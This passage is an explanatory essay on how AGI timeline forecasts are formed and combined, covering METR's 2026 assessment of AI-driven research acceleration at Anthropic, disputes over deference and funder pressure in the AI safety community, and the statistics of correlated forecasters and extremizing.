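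The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

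METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Less secrecy had been possible earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their best internal models for a different purpose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, with noted exceptions, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

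The redactions matter most for the claim that AI caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the full version, yet she called it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years.

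Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 in the published index to AI gives the same figure. Using the figure of 1.4 for all developers would give only 1.3, and attributing half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI instead of 80% would give about 1.45. The result mattered a great deal to the team because, less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of its model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%. After the assessment, the team revised the chance of an AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 to between 35% and 65%. Readers cannot fully check whether that revision was justified, because it relies on a number whose supporting evidence is not public.

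Deferring to METR may still be sensible, because people who can't check its arguments can at least see that it has been willing to publish conclusions Anthropic wouldn't welcome. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

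### Who moved in November 2026

Cotra published the day after the assessment. Kokotajlo and Lifland had commented on her draft, and their own team published its revision four days after hers. Paul Christiano then told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that there was a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slowed. By November 19 the story had reached the defence press, where Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

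Cotra, Kokotajlo and Christiano were among the five people named most often in Clarke's 2022 survey. Someone who divided their trust among all three would have heard three alarming updates in under two weeks, but at least two of those updates relied heavily on the same hidden evidence. Christiano may have had more evidence because he had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking as a private citizen.

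Patel's history is evidence against the idea that listeners simply adopt famous authors' views. He interviewed Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, both persuasive advocates of early dates, at length when their texts came out. But in June 2025 he wrote that he didn't think AGI was right around the corner, mainly because AI systems couldn't learn on the job as people do. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and lists him among the people who revised their timelines after METR's assessment.

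Others resisted the assessment or changed their minds about it. Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with it after two weeks of thought, as he describes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, so people who think superintelligence will have to wait for data from outside the laboratory have no reason to change their views. He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which, rather than help from AI, would explain part of the acceleration.

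His sharpest objection concerns a number that had seemed to confirm the rest. Cotra reasoned that if AI had doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers far more. If software and computing power each contribute half of progress, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If researchers and experiments matter equally to software, tripling its progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she estimated that researchers had been sped up roughly tenfold, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

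The match is less impressive than it looks, because twelve would have seemed to fit almost anything METR found. The same steps turn METR's full range, 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, into a labour speed-up of 2.6 to 25 times. The figure of twelve came from Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. Tadepalli calculates that even with a speed-up of seven, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3.

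Tadepalli thinks people updated too quickly, while Mowshowitz complained that they had waited for METR before updating. Both could be right about different readers, since some had ignored the companies' statements all year and others had believed them.

### How much weight a record earns

When readers can't see a speaker's evidence, the speaker's past predictions are one of the few things they can check. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued on the EA Forum that people in effective altruism gave Yudkowsky's views more weight than his record had earned. As a young man, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone, probably within about a decade. In the 2000s he had been confident that AI would leap suddenly to superintelligence, although the arguments for this had significant gaps at the time. Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky had developed many of the original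 arguments about AI risk and had perhaps thought about them for longer than anyone. But he thought the failed predictions at least cancelled this out, so Yudkowsky deserved no more deference than other established researchers.

To show how much people deferred, Garfinkel pointed to "Death with Dignity", a post from that April in which Yudkowsky treated human extinction as all but certain. It caused a great stir without making any substantial new argument, and Garfinkel couldn't imagine it having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it. The post comes about as close as any text on record to owing its influence entirely to its author. But Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 both appeared within a week of it and may explain some of the reaction, and the stir on the forum doesn't show whether anyone's timeline changed.

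Some readers objected that Garfinkel had cherry-picked his examples and was judging Yudkowsky by opinions he held when he was very young. Garfinkel had himself called the examples cherry-picked, and later wrote that he should have explained that he mostly chose the ones that came to mind. He didn't accept the excuse of youth, because few people of that age found an organisation based on such a prediction, and because the prediction so closely resembled Yudkowsky's 2022 predictions about AI.

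The alignment researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record comes with working on something new, and that most other researchers had no comparable failures because they had made no comparably bold claims. He also warned that scoring people this way rewards those who report all-things-considered views and punishes those who state their independent impressions. Readers who then defer to the best scorers, he argued, end up following people who are themselves following others, and those doing original work lose influence. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without deserving unusual trust in their probabilities.

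Ngo thought the exact probabilities seldom mattered. If Yudkowsky was twice as confident as he should be, a funder could discount his numbers and still learn from him which ideas to take seriously. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe from AI at about 99.99%. On that view, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000, because AI destroys the rest anyway. Shah put the chance below 50%, which means that preventing the pandemic matters in more than half of worlds. A funder choosing between AI and biosecurity would need to know which estimate to believe.

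Ngo also argued that effective altruists had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and he found this shift more compelling than any of Garfinkel's examples. The strength of this argument depends on why they moved. If Garfinkel was right that many of them were deferring to Yudkowsky, their agreement partly repeated his own opinion, so it can't also be a reason to defer to him more.

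## Testimony about funding, status and pressure to agree

Garfinkel and Ngo were arguing about how far to trust a widely admired thinker. Others in the same community say that money, secrecy and fear of ridicule have also affected the dates people give for AGI. They disagree about whether these pressures made AGI look too distant or too close.

### Pressure towards later dates

Kokotajlo made the first complaint in 2021, in his exchange with the user who objected to his calling 20 years a "long" timeline. He said that there was a stigma against early dates among the wider public, and that people who expected AGI within 15 years often didn't say so openly, or were evasive about their reasons because they thought spreading them was dangerous.

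The other user concluded instead that, because almost nobody had publicly defended a date less than 20 years away, readers could only take such dates on trust, and that this might start a cascade towards them. Kokotajlo answered that the people whose views he respected had medians between 2 and 40 years away, and that people who said 50 or more were "pretty silly". But he seems to have decided whom to respect partly by their dates, so the agreement among those people is weak evidence.

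Silence can mislead newcomers even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five researchers expect AGI in 2032 and five expect it in 2050. If four of those who expect it in 2032 keep quiet, a newcomer hears six dates with an average of 2047, although the average of all ten is 2041.

A LessWrong user recalled a private talk in 2018 whose hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that other people would hear that AI was important and get involved without believing that it was dangerous. The user said there were about two hosts, who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI or were senior advisers to it, but wouldn't name them or give details. The philosopher William MacAskill separately recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had timelines of 10 to 20 years in 2017. This fits the user's story, but he may have been thinking of the same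 people.

Outsiders cannot tell whether people who cite secret reasons for expecting AGI soon are bluffing. When one essayist told an outsider that many of the reasons were secret, the outsider replied that this was a very good lie because nobody could disprove it.

### Whether a funder's date governed its grants

In a December 2025 post on the EA Forum and LessWrong, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky asked readers to challenge his view that Open Philanthropy had based its AI funding on a median timeline of 30 years or more until ChatGPT appeared, and had promoted that timeline at the expense of ones he considered saner. He recalled its staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly that view. To change his mind, he wanted evidence that people with shorter timelines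 had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind them. Evidence that it had tolerated internal dissent would not be enough.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that, as far as he could tell, most of the organisation's AI safety money had been aimed at scenarios where AI arrived in less than 30 years. Many staff thought those scenarios were easier to influence, and many had median estimates under 30 years. He cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that he gave AI risk such high priority partly because he put the chance of AGI by 2036 above 10%.

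A funder whose median forecast for AGI is late can still reasonably spend most of its money on early scenarios. Suppose it sees only a 10% chance of AGI within 20 years, but thinks preparing for early AGI would do ten times as much good if AGI came early as preparing for late AGI would if it came late. Preparing for early AGI is then slightly better value (0.1 × 10 = 1, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9). If the funder raised the chance to 50%, preparing for early AGI would have ten times the value of preparing for late AGI (5 against 0.5). So the forecast date still matters, including for how much to spend on AI at all.

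Karnofsky, who oversaw the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, wrote that he had spent significant time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. At the time of the dispute he put it above 50% by about 2031. The 2021 figures don't depend on his memory, because he had published much the same ones in a blog post that *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* set out to criticise. He accepted that his earlier timelines might count as bad. But he thought that doing what people with the shortest timelines wanted would often have been worse, since many of them wanted less work on policy.

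These replies answer Yudkowsky's claim about grants better than his claim about publicity. The longest reply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* appears to be Rohin Shah's. Its author had been at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy funded and where Shah did his doctorate. He agreed that, if the organisation had to be given a single view around 2020, a median timeline of about 30 years was fair. He denied that it had set out to promote that view, and recalled that one of its other reports implied a later date and that Davidson's implied an earlier one.

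Outsiders could read Open Philanthropy's reports more easily than they could work out the reasoning behind its grants. Someone who copied its best-known forecast would have said 2050, even while the organisation was spending money in case AGI came by 2036. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser complained of a growing number of misconceptions about what his team at Open Philanthropy funded and why.

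Davidson's report, which gave an earlier date, came out two months after ChatGPT, and this timing could raise the suspicion that Open Philanthropy had held it back until early dates became respectable. An engineer who worked on the report said that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT. Shah added that a large organisation could hardly have noticed the change in opinion, altered its strategy and polished a long report in two months.

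### Whether grantees told the funder what it wanted to hear

Yudkowsky also thought that people who depend on a funder learn which views it likes. But when Shah asked someone from Open Philanthropy what they believed about a question, they declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to copy them. He found this frustrating, and argued that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to adopt the funder's beliefs without question. He granted that researchers might have conformed anyway. Withholding an opinion in a meeting also does little to prevent copying once a colleague has published a long report on the same subject.

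This account doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's memory of being told the house view, since different staff may have behaved differently. Shah agreed that some communities had deferred a lot to Open Philanthropy, but guessed that this was due more to its reputation for good thinking than to its funding. He thought the rationalist community around LessWrong deferred to Yudkowsky for similar reasons, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred. Clarke's survey fits Shah's guess, because Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo were among the people named most often and neither ran a large fund.

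In one example that others could check, Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. He suggested that they had sensed what Open Philanthropy wanted. Another participant pointed out that Cotra's report had predicted a $1 billion training run in 2025. The superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. If they had been copying Open Philanthropy, they would have expected much faster progress.

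Yudkowsky answered that the organisation may have secretly wanted critics who expected AI later than it did. He cited an essay contest in which, he said, it gave all the prize money to arguments for later dates and lower risk. The participant replied that one could just as plausibly argue that the organisation would want forecasts more extreme than its own, to look moderate.

If pressure from a funder can explain forecasts both earlier and later than the funder's own, forecasts alone can't show whether the pressure existed. A simpler explanation is that the superforecasters underestimated AI, as Todd's scoring also suggests. Open Philanthropy hadn't specifically funded the tournament, but two months after the tournament ended, it recommended $6.3 million for the organisers' future research. Yudkowsky conceded that he should give somewhat more weight to the view that superforecasters were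 simply bad at predicting AI.

There is better evidence that the funder cared about its own reputation. According to a commenter, its report on a grant to MIRI said that it considered any amount from $0.5 million to $1.5 million reasonable, and chose the lowest because of the signal a larger grant would send. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that the funder worried about being associated with MIRI. Neither story is directly about timelines. But if researchers knew that MIRI's reputation had cost it money, some may have become more careful about sounding like MIRI, including in their timelines.

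### Pressure towards earlier dates

By late 2025 some people were complaining of the opposite pressure. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) wrote that most resources for reducing existential risk were being spent on the presumption that AGI is less than a decade away. He thought this consensus was "somewhat overconfident" and also less of a consensus than it seems. He wanted people to admit when they hold this view only because everyone else seems to, or because particular thinkers do. He could then criticise those thinkers' arguments instead of attacking "an amorphous unaccountable ooze".

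Benson-Tilsen gave himself as an example of someone who had deferred. In 2016 he would have given technical reasons for working on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, but he now says he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did. He thinks such deference led the field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build AGI. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, replied that people making a career of AI safety should have studied such questions for themselves. He asked whether they had deferred because an organisation Yudkowsky founded was paying them. Benson-Tilsen said that being paid had made him feel more obliged not to defer.

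In another discussion, Benson-Tilsen said he had talked to more than five funders about enhancing human intelligence, and all of them had dismissed it because timelines were short. He favours such work, so he may remember refusals well, and a funder who dislikes a project for other reasons can also use short timelines as a polite excuse. Still, if his memory is right, these funders were using a shared belief about timelines to decide which projects to consider. *Enough about AI timelines*, a forum post from April 2025, describes people giving up projects that might not reach their peak until 2029, then spending months looking for faster projects that are worse.

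Dropping slow projects makes sense if the dates are right. Suppose a project takes fifteen years and will be worthless if AGI arrives first. A funder who gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving first should value the project at 30% of what it would otherwise be worth. If the funder's independent impression is only 40%, the project is worth twice as much on that view, or 60%. If several funders took the 70% from the same source, an applicant will keep getting the same answer from each of them.

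Benson-Tilsen is reluctant even to state a probability. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he writes that doing so seems to contribute to information cascades and hides the useful reasoning. Precise numbers help prevent cascades in the economists' models, but those models assume listeners know who has heard whom. His worry makes more sense when listeners don't know this.

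He also claimed that many people's short timelines are based on "vibes". In his view, these people can repeat good arguments for an early date but didn't reach the date by thinking about those arguments. He said he could tell because they can't discuss examples, open questions or what the disagreement depends on. One person replied that most of their own views came from other people's ideas, but that they had evaluated those ideas, and that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models had greatly reduced their uncertainty. Another said that people form beliefs this way about almost everything that is hard to verify, and that it often works reasonably well.

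Benson-Tilsen largely accepted the second reply, but he thought timelines were an especially bad subject for such trust because the field is very uncertain and full of hype, and many decisions depend on the answer. He noted that whole communities feel sure COVID came from a market while others feel sure it came from a laboratory.

His conversational test shows whether someone understands the arguments, but a person who fails it may still have chosen a good source. Even specialists rely on sources for part of their view. Cotra, whom so many people named in 2022, has since written that she defers a lot to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They probably know more than she does about what current systems can do.

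### Selection and the treatment of critics

Some of the agreement may come from selection instead of pressure. Funders may choose applicants who already share their timelines, and people who can't get funding for slow projects may leave. Yudkowsky expected that both selection and pressure had affected Open Philanthropy's grantees, but had no estimate of how much each contributed.

To distinguish selection from pressure or persuasion, a researcher would need to know what people believed before they applied for funding. If grantees already gave dates close to the funder's in their applications, the funder selected people who agreed with it. If their dates moved towards the funder's after the grant, and rejected applicants' dates did not, pressure or persuasion is more likely. Recollections seldom include this information.

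Selection also affects crowds that nobody funds. One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thought that Metaculus, and especially Manifold, had disproportionately many users who worry about AI or work in it. Such a crowd could give earlier dates than superforecasters do even if none of its members felt pressure to agree.

Critics of early dates can also drop out of a discussion. The commenter under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* who described "anti-deference" towards Gary Marcus also complained that people in AI safety ignore entire fields with few connections to them, such as mainstream cognitive science and the history of technology. Another commenter thought that the EA Forum's high expectations of rigour led some people with novel views to post elsewhere. Those people may feel no pressure to change their minds, but the forum's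 readers hear from them less.

It is often reasonable to ignore a critic's forecast, but seldom reasonable to move one's own in the opposite direction. Suppose Ann believes that Marcus would say AGI is far away whether it was or not. Then she learns nothing when he says so, and she should not change her estimate of when AGI will arrive. Moving it earlier would make sense only if she thought he was more likely to call AGI distant when it is near than when it is distant. If people regularly move their estimates earlier after hearing from Marcus, they are probably reacting to which side he is on.

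It can be hard to tell a reflexive rejection from a considered one. When Landau Taylor argued against forecasting AI timelines in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one reader called that section among the worst things they had heard from him. The reader also said they respected him a lot and gave reasons for what may sound like a tribal verdict, complaining that he seemed to reject probabilistic reasoning and to demand proof from only one side.

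### How far to trust these memories

Participants in the dispute were able to check some of each other's statements, and several were wrong:

- MacAskill remembered that in 2017 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had a median 15 years away. Ord looked up his own record and found that it was 17.
- Yudkowsky remembered superforecasters giving AI a 1% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. Another participant found that the tournament's report implied at least 5%.
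- One participant believed that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded a set of AI forecasts commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt replied that it had.

These are facts about numbers and grants, which are probably easier to remember correctly than how free people felt to disagree eight years ago.

Ord's record is more useful than anyone's memory of the period. In 2017 he asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probabilities for the arrival of AGI as curves, without seeing each other's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six were less than 20 years away, which counts strongly against Yudkowsky's claim that Oxford's effective altruists shared a median of 30 years or more. But the record doesn't show that the eight reached their dates independently. They couldn't copy each other's curves during the exercise, but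 they could have been influenced by other people's views beforehand, and MacAskill recalls that a couple of leading researchers had been arguing for five-year timelines around then.

Most of these witnesses also have something at stake. MIRI had sought Open Philanthropy's money, Shah had worked at a centre it funded, Karnofsky was defending his own decisions, and Benson-Tilsen wants funders to support slower work. Their statements against their own side therefore deserve more weight. Shah conceded that Open Philanthropy could fairly be described as having a 30-year median, and Benson-Tilsen admitted that he had once given technical reasons for work he had chosen mainly out of deference.

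First-hand accounts like these are reasonable evidence of particular events, such as a staff member withholding an opinion from grantees. They can't show how many people changed their timelines as a result, especially if Shah is right that people underestimate their own deference.

The people who alleged herding also saw pressure against their own views about AGI. Kokotajlo expected it early and Yudkowsky thought a 30-year median too long, and both saw pressure towards late dates. Kokotajlo's opponent in 2021 and Benson-Tilsen both doubted that the case for early dates was as strong as its supporters assumed, and they worried about pressure towards early dates. People probably notice pressure most when it pushes against what they believe, so these complaints are poor evidence about which direction most of the pressure came from.

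All the accusations could be true. The complaints about late dates are mostly about the years before ChatGPT, and Benson-Tilsen's are about the years after it. Even in the same period, a researcher might have been embarrassed to say 2030 to academics and 2070 to friends in AI safety. Open Philanthropy could also have pulled people in both directions. A median of 2050 seemed late to Kokotajlo, but a participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that many effective altruists had even later dates at the time. Karnofsky wrote that Cotra's report had lengthened his timelines but may have shortened some other people's. A trusted source with a date in the middle can draw people toward it from both sides without changing their average much.

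Evidence that a group herded towards late dates in 2021 wouldn't show that its early dates in 2025 were right, because the group may have herded towards those too. Yudkowsky thought that only ChatGPT had broken the earlier logjam. If so, dates stayed late until people saw striking public evidence, which is how an information cascade should end. If deference now keeps dates early in the same way, a year or two of clearly disappointing models should make many people's dates later quite quickly. People who had worked out their dates for themselves would move later too, so to tell the two groups apart, a researcher would also need to ask whether people could say which results had changed their minds.

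## How many independent forecasts there are and how to keep them independent

Someone who hears twenty forecasters give similar AGI timelines has to decide how much evidence they add up to, whatever the reason they agree. Statisticians have a formula for this that uses the number of forecasters and the correlation between their errors, but nobody knows that correlation for AGI.

### What twenty forecasts are worth

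Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and have no general bias towards early or late dates. Each one's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation *r*. To get the variance of their average, we add up *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ², then divide by *n*². The result is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent forecasters has variance σ²/*m*. The two averages are equally accurate when

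*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This *m* is the effective number of forecasts. Twenty forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth 20/6.7, or about three independent ones. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, so even a million such forecasters are worth only 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985) called limits of this kind "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

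The limit exists because averaging cancels only the errors that forecasters don't share. If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of ten years and *r* is 0.3, the shared part has a standard deviation of about 5.5 years and stays in the average however many forecasters are added.

Suppose Ann works out a date of 2050 by herself and then hears that twenty other people average 2035. Suppose also that she is as accurate as each of them and that her error is unrelated to theirs. She should count her own date as one forecast and their average as *m* forecasts.

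| Correlation between errors | What 20 forecasts are worth | Most that any number could be worth | Typical error of the average | Ann's new date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | No limit | 2.2 years | 2036 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 | 3.8 years | 2037 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.8 years | 2039 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 years | 2041 |

The correlation changes Ann's date by a few years, but it makes a bigger difference to how sure she should be. If the correlation is 0.1, the average of the twenty forecasts will usually be within eight years of the truth. If it is 0.7, the average could easily be off by fifteen. Twenty more forecasters would help a little at 0.1, raising the effective number from 6.9 to 8.2, but would add almost nothing at 0.7.

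### Why nobody can measure the correlation for AGI

Researchers can measure *r* when they know the right answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

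Nobody can measure the correlation between forecasters' errors about AGI dates, because AGI has not arrived by any definition that forecasters agree on. Even after it arrived, each forecaster would have only one known error, and measuring a correlation takes many. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate, which nobody can check for AGI. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives an exact ratio of variances only when the forecasters' errors have equal variances.

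How often forecasters agree does not show how correlated their errors are. If Ben always takes Ann's date and adds ten years, they never agree, yet their errors correlate perfectly. Two excellent weather forecasters may agree nearly every day because both are nearly always right, and their rare mistakes may still be unrelated.

*The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) questions an assumption in the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's published proof that agreement among more independent experts is more reliable. The proof assumes that closely connected experts agree on true claims no more often than independent experts do. Suppose that, out of 100 claims, two independent experts both accept 25, of which 20 are true, while two experts who influence each other both accept 40. On Dellsén's assumption, the 15 extra claims must all be false, so the connected pair is right about only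 50% of the claims they agree on, compared with 80% for the independent pair. But if the 15 are all true, the connected pair is right about 87.5%. We can't tell which case holds just from knowing that the experts influence each other. Forecasters who agree because they all read one very good analysis could be like the connected pair in the second case.

A high correlation between forecasters' errors would not prove that they had copied each other, because a war over Taiwan or an unexpected breakthrough would make nearly everyone wrong in the same direction.

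Researchers could at least estimate *r* from questions that do get answered, such as questions about benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue. The correlation for AGI is probably higher, since a twenty-year forecast leaves more room for surprises that affect everyone's forecasts. A value between 0.3 and 0.7 seems more plausible than 0.1, though this is a guess. Twenty forecasts from language models are probably even less independent, given that Spiro found a correlation of 0.77.

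### Grouping forecasts by source

If forecasters say where their dates come from, a reader can average within each source first and then across sources. Suppose ten people give a date for AGI. Seven extended METR's time-horizon trend, and their dates average 2032. Two relied on the large survey of AI researchers, and their dates average 2046. The tenth built her own model and says 2054. The simple average is 2037. Averaging the three groups instead gives 2044, because METR's trend then counts for a third of the result rather than 70%.

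Whether 2044 is the better estimate depends on how much more alike errors are within a source than between sources. The table compares the two methods for this example, again assuming a typical individual error of ten years.

| Correlation within a source | Correlation between sources | Typical error, simple average | Typical error, grouped average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.4 years | 6.6 years |
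| 0.53 | 0.34 | 7.0 years | 7.0 years |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.3 years | 5.9 years |

Grouping helps when people who share a source add little of their own, as in the first row. If they used METR's data but judged everything else for themselves, as in the last row, grouping loses information by giving Dana as much weight as seven other people together. The middle row uses correlations that *SynthAVE* (2026) measured among 21 AI judges that checked product descriptions for online shops. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges built on the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. With those figures, the two methods do equally well.

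Grouping also requires deciding who belongs together. Clarke's clusters put Kokotajlo in a group of his own, for example, although he has argued for early dates using Cotra's model. The sources may also differ in quality, and if METR's trend is the best evidence available, it should get more than a third of the weight. A careful reader could calculate both averages and treat the gap between them as a warning. In this example, someone who quotes 2037 without mentioning 2044 is assuming that the seven people thought independently.

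### When to push an average towards certainty

People who combine probabilities sometimes move the average closer to 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing. Suppose five forecasters start from even odds on AGI by 2035, and after studying the question they all say 70%. If each found separate evidence, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, and together they justify a probability of 98.6%. If all five relied on the same report, the probability is still 70%. If three relied on the same report and the other two each found separate evidence, it is 93%.

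So extremizing is justified to the extent that forecasters know different things. If the five had all read the same report and had already become more confident after hearing each other, extremizing would add to the double counting.

Evidence from forecasting tournaments fits this. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) found that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needed little or no extremizing, because the members had already shared most of what they knew. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) reaches the same conclusion for close collaborators in general and recommends heavy extremizing when forecasts come from widely different sources. Colleagues who discuss METR's results with each other are more like the superforecaster team than like those varied sources.

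Many methods push forecasts away from 50%, but Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that the push should be away from the probability people would have given before seeing the evidence. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

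Pushing a combined forecast away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction for early AGI dates. Suppose two forecasters would both have given AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, but each has separate evidence that raises their forecast to 30%. Combining their evidence gives 62%, whereas pushing the forecast away from 50% gives less than 30%.

Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that when forecasters share information, the best combined forecast can be less extreme than the average. For AGI, forecasters disagree about the starting probability and don't know how much their evidence overlaps. It is therefore safer not to adjust an average unless one can list the separate pieces of evidence behind it.

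### How deferring helps a person and hurts the group

Suppose a hundred forecasters and Dana, whom they all admire, each have a typical error of ten years, and all their errors are independent. If the hundred ignore her, their average has a typical error of one year. If each moves halfway towards her date, each person's typical error falls from 10 years to 7.1, because half of their own error and half of hers partly cancel out. But everyone's date now contains half of Dana's error, so the typical error of the average rises from one year to five.

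Each of the hundred forecasters was right to listen to Dana if they only wanted a more accurate date for themselves, but doing so made the average of their answers less accurate. This effect is smaller if their errors were already correlated. If the correlation between any two people's errors, including Dana's, was 0.3, moving halfway to Dana's date would reduce each person's typical error from 10 years to 8.1 and raise the average's typical error from 5.5 years to 6.9.

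Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) argue in *The Independence Thesis* that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and irrational individuals a rational one. Frey and van de Rijt (2021) show the first case in an experiment reported in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*. People took turns choosing between two answers, and some could see how many earlier people had chosen each. Those who saw the counts were right more often individually, but their majorities were wrong more often. In one laboratory session, the majority was right on 17 of 25 questions when people saw the counts and on 24 when they didn't. Other sessions had smaller gaps, such as 21 against 22, and one was a tie. Frey and van de Rijt report that in all the rest, people who answered independently produced more correct majorities.

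In a second, online experiment, up to 100 people answered each question in turn. On easy questions, later people eventually corrected early mistakes. On difficult ones, they never did, according to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary by the European University Institute. The date of AGI is surely a difficult question, but these people, unlike most forecasters, could give only one of two answers.

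### Forecasting first and talking afterwards

The remedy with the best evidence is to have people write down a forecast before they see anyone else's. Frey and van de Rijt point to earlier experiments in which crowds did better when members first voted independently and then revised their votes. They blame the damage in their own experiment on the lack of an independent first vote. The earnings-forecasting site Estimize also got a more accurate average after it hid the crowd's forecast.

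A forecasting site could hide its current AGI date until a user has entered one, then let the user revise. It could publish the average of the first answers next to the average of the revised ones. Users could still learn from the crowd's forecast, and readers would see how far it had moved users' answers. An organisation could likewise collect everyone's dates before a strategy meeting and have the most senior person speak last.

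Hiding a forecast helps less when people already know it. Most people who would visit an AGI forecasting site have heard several famous forecasts, so their first answers would be less independent than those of someone guessing a small company's earnings. Hiding forecasts should work best with newcomers and on questions for which nobody has published a forecast.

People who have thought for themselves may still hide what they think. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on eliciting and combining forecasts, describes a payment scheme for questions whose answers nobody will learn for decades. Prelec proposed the scheme in 2004 and called it Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives a forecast and also predicts what the others will say. The organisers pay people for predicting the others well, and for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted. Under the scheme's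 assumptions, nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. This could help with dates that people are embarrassed to give in public. It wouldn't make forecasts independent, though, because someone who copied a date and sincerely believes it would be telling the truth.

### Saying where a date came from

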